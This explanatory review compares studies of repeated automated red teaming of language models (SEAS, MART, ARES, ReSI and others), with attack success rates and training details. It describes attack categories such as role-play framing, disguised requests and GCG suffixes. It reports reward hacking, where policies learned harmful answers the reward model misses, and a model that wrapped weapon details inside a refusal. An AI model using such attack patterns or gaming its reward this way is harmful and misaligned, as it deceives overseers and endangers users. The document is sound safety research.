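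Synthetic answers may not expose this error. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, models of the same size, trained the same way, wrote the synthetic answers, checked them and judged the policy during training. If these models all fail to detect one kind of harm, the answers used to set the weights can contain the same mistake as the reward. The automated tests also reused the judge's propositions. The researchers acknowledge that this could produce correlated errors, so they added human reviews and outside judges.

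In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) study how to choose among many safety rules. They had GPT-4 write 400 rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of answers, their method selects the five rules on which the two answers' ratings differ most, with a preference for rules relevant to the prompt. It labels the answer with the higher average rating on those five rules as preferred. They then train a reward model on the labeled pairs.

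Suppose a judge rates two answers from 0 to 1 on each of 100 rules. The safer answer leads by 0.8 on a rule against helping with violence, trails by 0.05 on each of 20 rules about minor matters and ties on the rest. Averaging all 100 rules favours the more dangerous answer, because the 20 small differences add up to 1, which is more than 0.8. Adding only the five largest differences favours the safer answer by 0.8 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.6.

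Li and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that choosing the rules with the largest differences gives the most information about the true preference. In practice, a large difference can also come from a large mistake by the judge, and the method would then select the rule the judge got wrong. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest safety score on RewardBench in January 2025, ahead of more than 160 others. This is good evidence that such labels can train an accurate reward model, but the benchmark contains no answers from a policy that has been learning to exploit that model.

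With written rules, a red team still has to find each new kind of failure, but it might need dozens of unsafe responses rather than thousands. Instead of collecting new pairs, the developer can add a proposition, label a modest number of examples to test the judge, and apply the new rule to every later answer. Mu and colleagues found this much faster than collecting human labels again.

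## What happens when red teaming is repeated

An attack stops working once training has fixed the weakness it exposed, so a developer who red-teams the same system again finds fewer failures, and each one costs more to find. The remaining failures also tend to be of a different kind. How quickly a set of attacks becomes less effective depends largely on whether the attacker changes along with the policy.

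### The second round of ARES

When Liang and colleagues attacked their repaired system, the discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The remaining failures often involved complex reasoning, or ambiguous requests where people could disagree about whether an answer was harmful. They think removing these failures would typically make the policy overcautious, so automated repair should target only clear-cut failures.

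This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives no counts of the different kinds of failure and reports no second repair, so its prediction about over-refusal is untested. Some of the 4.3% may not be failures a developer would want to remove. The judge model gives even a vague answer with no actionable guidance a score of 1 instead of 0. If the second round counted every score above 0 as a failure, it included cautious, harmless answers.

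The low rate may also overstate how safe the system had become. Liang and colleagues don't say whether the second round used a new attacking model or new lists of topics and tactics. If it reused the old ones, the policy had already trained on similar prompts, and the reward model had trained on harmful answers written by the same attacking model. The drop would then partly reflect how well the system recognized this attacker.

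Results on other prompts suggest a smaller improvement. On HarmBench, StrongReject and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of answers that weren't completely safe fell by a factor of five to seven, while the discovery rate fell by a factor of about 15. The measures aren't quite comparable, because the discovery rate also counts errors made by the reward model alone.

### An attacker that learns too

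In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a developer can miss by reusing the same attacker. They trained an attacking model and a policy against each other for three rounds, starting both from a version of Llama-3-8B without safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts, the policy answered each five times, and a judge model labelled the 125,000 answers.

Training used only a small part of this material. About 4,800 pairs trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had worked over ones that had failed. Another 2,000 pairs trained the policy to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one to the same prompt. Both models were trained with DPO. The policy also received 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each later round.

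Diao and colleagues then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the policy. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attacker | Original policy | Policy after round 1 | Policy after round 2 | Policy after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
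| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

In the top row, the rate fell to about one-eighteenth of its starting value, a drop similar to the ARES result. But the newest attacker beat the final policy 74.0% of the time, more often than the original attacker had beaten the untrained policy. A developer who reran only the original attacker would have thought the policy nearly safe.

The table also gives a rough idea of how long attacks stay useful. Each round of training cut the success of the attacker used in that round by 52% to 75%. These figures are for new prompts from the same attacker, so a fixed set of old prompts would probably become less useful even faster.

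Updating the attacker can keep down the number of attempts red teaming takes. Against the final policy, the original attacker would need about 32,000 attempts to get 1,000 successes, while the newest would need about 1,350.

Some of the later attacks may have fooled the judge instead of the policy, because the attacker learned from the judge's labels. But the newest attacker also did better than the original against other models. Its success rate was 66.0% against GPT-4 Turbo, up from 16.0%, and 56.7% against Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, up from 6.0%.

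The newest attacker succeeded against Diao and colleagues' final policy 74.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for Meta's own safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B. Their fixed test did not reveal this gap, since its attacks succeeded about as often against their policy (7.0%) as against Meta's model (5.5%). Some of the gap is unsurprising, because the attacker had practised on earlier versions of their policy and not on Meta's model.

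### How later rounds look on fixed tests

In *MART*, an earlier project at Meta that used a similar loop, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand. They kept about 700 for testing and used the rest to train an attacking model. Their policy was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions on fewer than 4,000 examples. In each round, the attacking model generated variations on its earlier successful prompts, and the policy answered them.

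Two existing reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, replaced human labellers. The attacker trained on prompts whose answers scored low on safety. The policy learned to imitate only answers that scored high on both measures, so it never trained on its unsafe answers.

The table shows the share of answers rated unsafe after each round. The safety reward model rated the answers in MART, and a judge model rated those in SEAS.

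| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART, own prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| MART, Anthropic's prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| SEAS, own prompts | 62.2% | 21.4% | 11.0% | 7.0% | – |
| SEAS, BeaverTails | 24.9% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% | – |
| SEAS, Anthropic's prompts | 20.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.5% | – |

The first round of red teaming produced about 60% of the total improvement in MART and between 74% and 93% in SEAS. MART's last round reduced the number of unsafe answers to 752 test prompts by only about eight, which could be due to chance.

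These tests miss most of what the later rounds achieved, so they don't show that one round is nearly enough. On Anthropic's prompts, the SEAS policy after round 3 was only 1.3 points better than the policy after round 1, but the two differed by 66 points against the attacker from round 2.

MART's attacker didn't keep up with the policy. Its success rate was 29.7% in the first round and 31.9% in the second, then fell to 20.3% in the third and 10.2% in the fourth. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because it had become hard to collect enough training data. They suggest that further progress would need human attackers or other attack methods. SEAS's attacker may have stayed effective for longer because it also learned from failed prompts, while MART's only imitated successful ones, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to be sure.

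Some attacks quickly lose their value. Ge and colleagues also tried GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. It drew the most harmful answers in the first round, but its success dropped after the policy had trained on such prompts once. The strings are ungrammatical and always come at the end, so a model can easily learn to recognize them. Training on them also did little to protect the policy from attacks in ordinary language.

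### The risk of keeping one reward model

Ge and colleagues used the same safety reward model to choose the training answers and to measure progress. Unsafe answers on their own test fell by 84.7% according to that model, but by only 53.7% according to human reviewers.

The reward model flagged more answers than people did before training (31.4% compared with 17.2%) but fewer after it (4.8% compared with 8.0%). One would expect this reversal if the policy had learned to write harmful answers that the reward model misses. But the evidence for reward hacking is mixed, because on Anthropic's prompts the reward model still flagged more answers than people did after training.

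Repeated red teaming makes this risk worse if the reward model never changes. The policy trains against the same blind spots in every round, and an attacker trained on the reward model's scores isn't rewarded for exposing them. Adv-RM avoided this by attacking and retraining the reward model itself.

SEAS also provides evidence about the value of unsafe answers as negative examples. Using the same data, Diao and colleagues trained one policy with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers and another to imitate only the safe answers, as in MART. After two rounds, attacks on their own test succeeded 11.0% of the time with DPO and 32.9% with imitation. After one round, imitation hadn't helped at all. Different training settings might have narrowed the gap, since imitation halved unsafe answers in MART's first round.

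### Failures that training creates

Dai and colleagues retrained their cost model in every round, so their work is more relevant to maintaining a safety reward model. They put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of RLHF, the first using mostly public prompts. The policy learned to handle most of the safety prompts, so before the second and third rounds the researchers red-teamed the latest version themselves and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original set didn't cover.

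Labellers compared three to six different answers to each prompt. This gave 3 to 15 preference pairs per prompt, so a small number of new attacks could produce several times as many pairs. After three rounds, the share of answers that labellers considered harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. The test included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so it became somewhat harder as the attacks improved.

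The successful attacks fell into four groups:

- The policy gave harmful information while also refusing or criticizing the request.
- The prompt asked the policy to play a role or imagine a situation.
- The prompt asked for the advantages of something harmful.
- The prompt demanded a fixed wording or format, such as a Python program, or hid the harmful request among other instructions.

The first group matters most for a reward model, which can easily misclassify such answers as refusals. In one example, the policy from the first round answered a question about murder weapons by refusing at the start and end but discussing suitable weapons in between. Dai and colleagues see such answers as an intermediate stage in training a model to be both helpful and harmless. If they are right, the first round of training helped create a kind of failure that would have been rare in the original red-team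 data.

The cost model's accuracy suggests that later answers were harder to judge. It classified 95.6% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Its accuracy at picking the more harmful of two answers stayed between 74% and 76%. Harder red-team prompts probably contributed to the drop in classification accuracy, and noisier labels may have too. Either way, developers should expect later rounds to need more careful labelling as well as more attempts.

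### Smaller rounds and unfamiliar attacks

More recent projects have automated more of the loop and tested the results on attacks from other sources. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, used four small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. To give all four a common baseline, they first removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on about 15,600 harmful answers.

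One attacking model then expanded harmful requests and another disguised their intent, while judge models scored the policy's answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers trained the policy whenever about 1,000 new preference pairs had accumulated. This led to between five and eight training updates, depending on the model, over 15 rounds of attacks that each sampled 1,000 prompts.

For comparison, they used the same training method on about 70,000 human-supervised pairs from a public dataset. The table shows the loop's average safety advantage over training on those pairs.

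| Test | Safety advantage of the loop |
|---|---|
| Six sets of harmful prompts | 17.1% |
| SALAD-Bench, a larger safety benchmark | 12.3% |
| Human ratings | 7.9% |

The loop's answers also did better in the human ratings, but by a smaller margin than in the automated ones. On the six sets of harmful prompts, the loop's answers scored 6.75% lower on helpfulness.

Saha and colleagues say the loop needed 6 to 11 times less training data. That count leaves out what the attackers started with, which included 12,400 seed prompts and 10,000 sentence pairs for the model that expanded them. The comparison also changes the prompts, answers and labels at once, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the number of rounds. Saha and colleagues also warn that the results may differ for models that already have some safety training, which most developers start from.

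*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the decision about how to train. In each round, three red-teaming methods attack the current policy. The system tests combinations of attack data and training methods in small pilot runs, then gives the most promising ones a full training run. The version with the largest safety gain becomes the next policy, as long as it still follows instructions well and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. If no version qualifies, the loop stops.

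The limits on lost abilities are relative to the original model, not the previous round. If each round could instead lose 2 points compared with the one before, five rounds could lose 10 points without breaking the rule. The training mix can also include examples from earlier rounds, because attacks that no longer find failures can still help keep old weaknesses from returning.

The most demanding test was X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation. Zheng and colleagues had kept it out of training. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The lowest rate among the frontier models they tested was 56.69%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. This is the best evidence among these projects that repeated red teaming can partly protect models against an unfamiliar kind of attack, though the search for good training methods, rather than the repetition,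 may explain some of the improvement.

### Several small rounds or one large set

In the most direct comparison, Diao and colleagues pooled the training data from all three SEAS rounds and trained the original policy on it in a single update. The table compares the result with the policy trained in three steps.

| | Original policy | One update | Three updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, own prompts | 62.2% | 26.8% | 7.0% |
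| Attack success, BeaverTails | 24.9% | 16.6% | 5.1% |
| Attack success, Anthropic's prompts | 20.4% | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| General ability (MT-Bench score) | 7.09 | 6.28 | 7.45 |

Three updates were clearly better on every measure. One likely reason is that the data from the second and third rounds contained answers by later versions of the policy, which the original policy might rarely have written. Another is that each update reset the starting policy that DPO compares against, so the policy could move further from the original.

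The single update may also have been a poor run. It lowered the policy's general ability, and training on the general pairs alone lowered it even more, to 6.06. Better training settings might therefore have closed part of the gap.

More importantly, the comparison holds the amount of data equal, but not its cost or how it was collected. A developer who wanted one large set would collect everything from the original policy, without training anything in between, so they wouldn't have answers from later policies or prompts from later attackers. Dai and colleagues also considered a single round, but they didn't train a policy that way because they needed the intermediate policies to find new attacks.

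The table shows the expected number of unsafe answers for each of three ways of generating 375,000 answers, the total generated in the three SEAS rounds. These numbers are estimated from the SEAS success rates, assuming the rates apply to each answer.

| Way of collecting | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| All from the original policy | 206,000 |
| Three rounds, same attacker throughout | 97,000 |
| Three rounds, updated attacker | 207,000 |

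If the developer updates the attacker, repeating red teaming barely reduces the number of unsafe answers collected. Training the attacker and the policy between rounds adds expense and time. If the attacker stays the same, the developer collects less than half as many unsafe answers, though some will be failures that the original policy didn't have.

A fair experiment would give both approaches the same total budget, including training and human checks, and test both policies with a new attacker that neither had trained against. MART, SEAS and the study by Saha and colleagues do not include such a test. Until someone runs one, the case for several rounds is strongest when the developer also updates the attacker, and much weaker when the developer repeats the same search.
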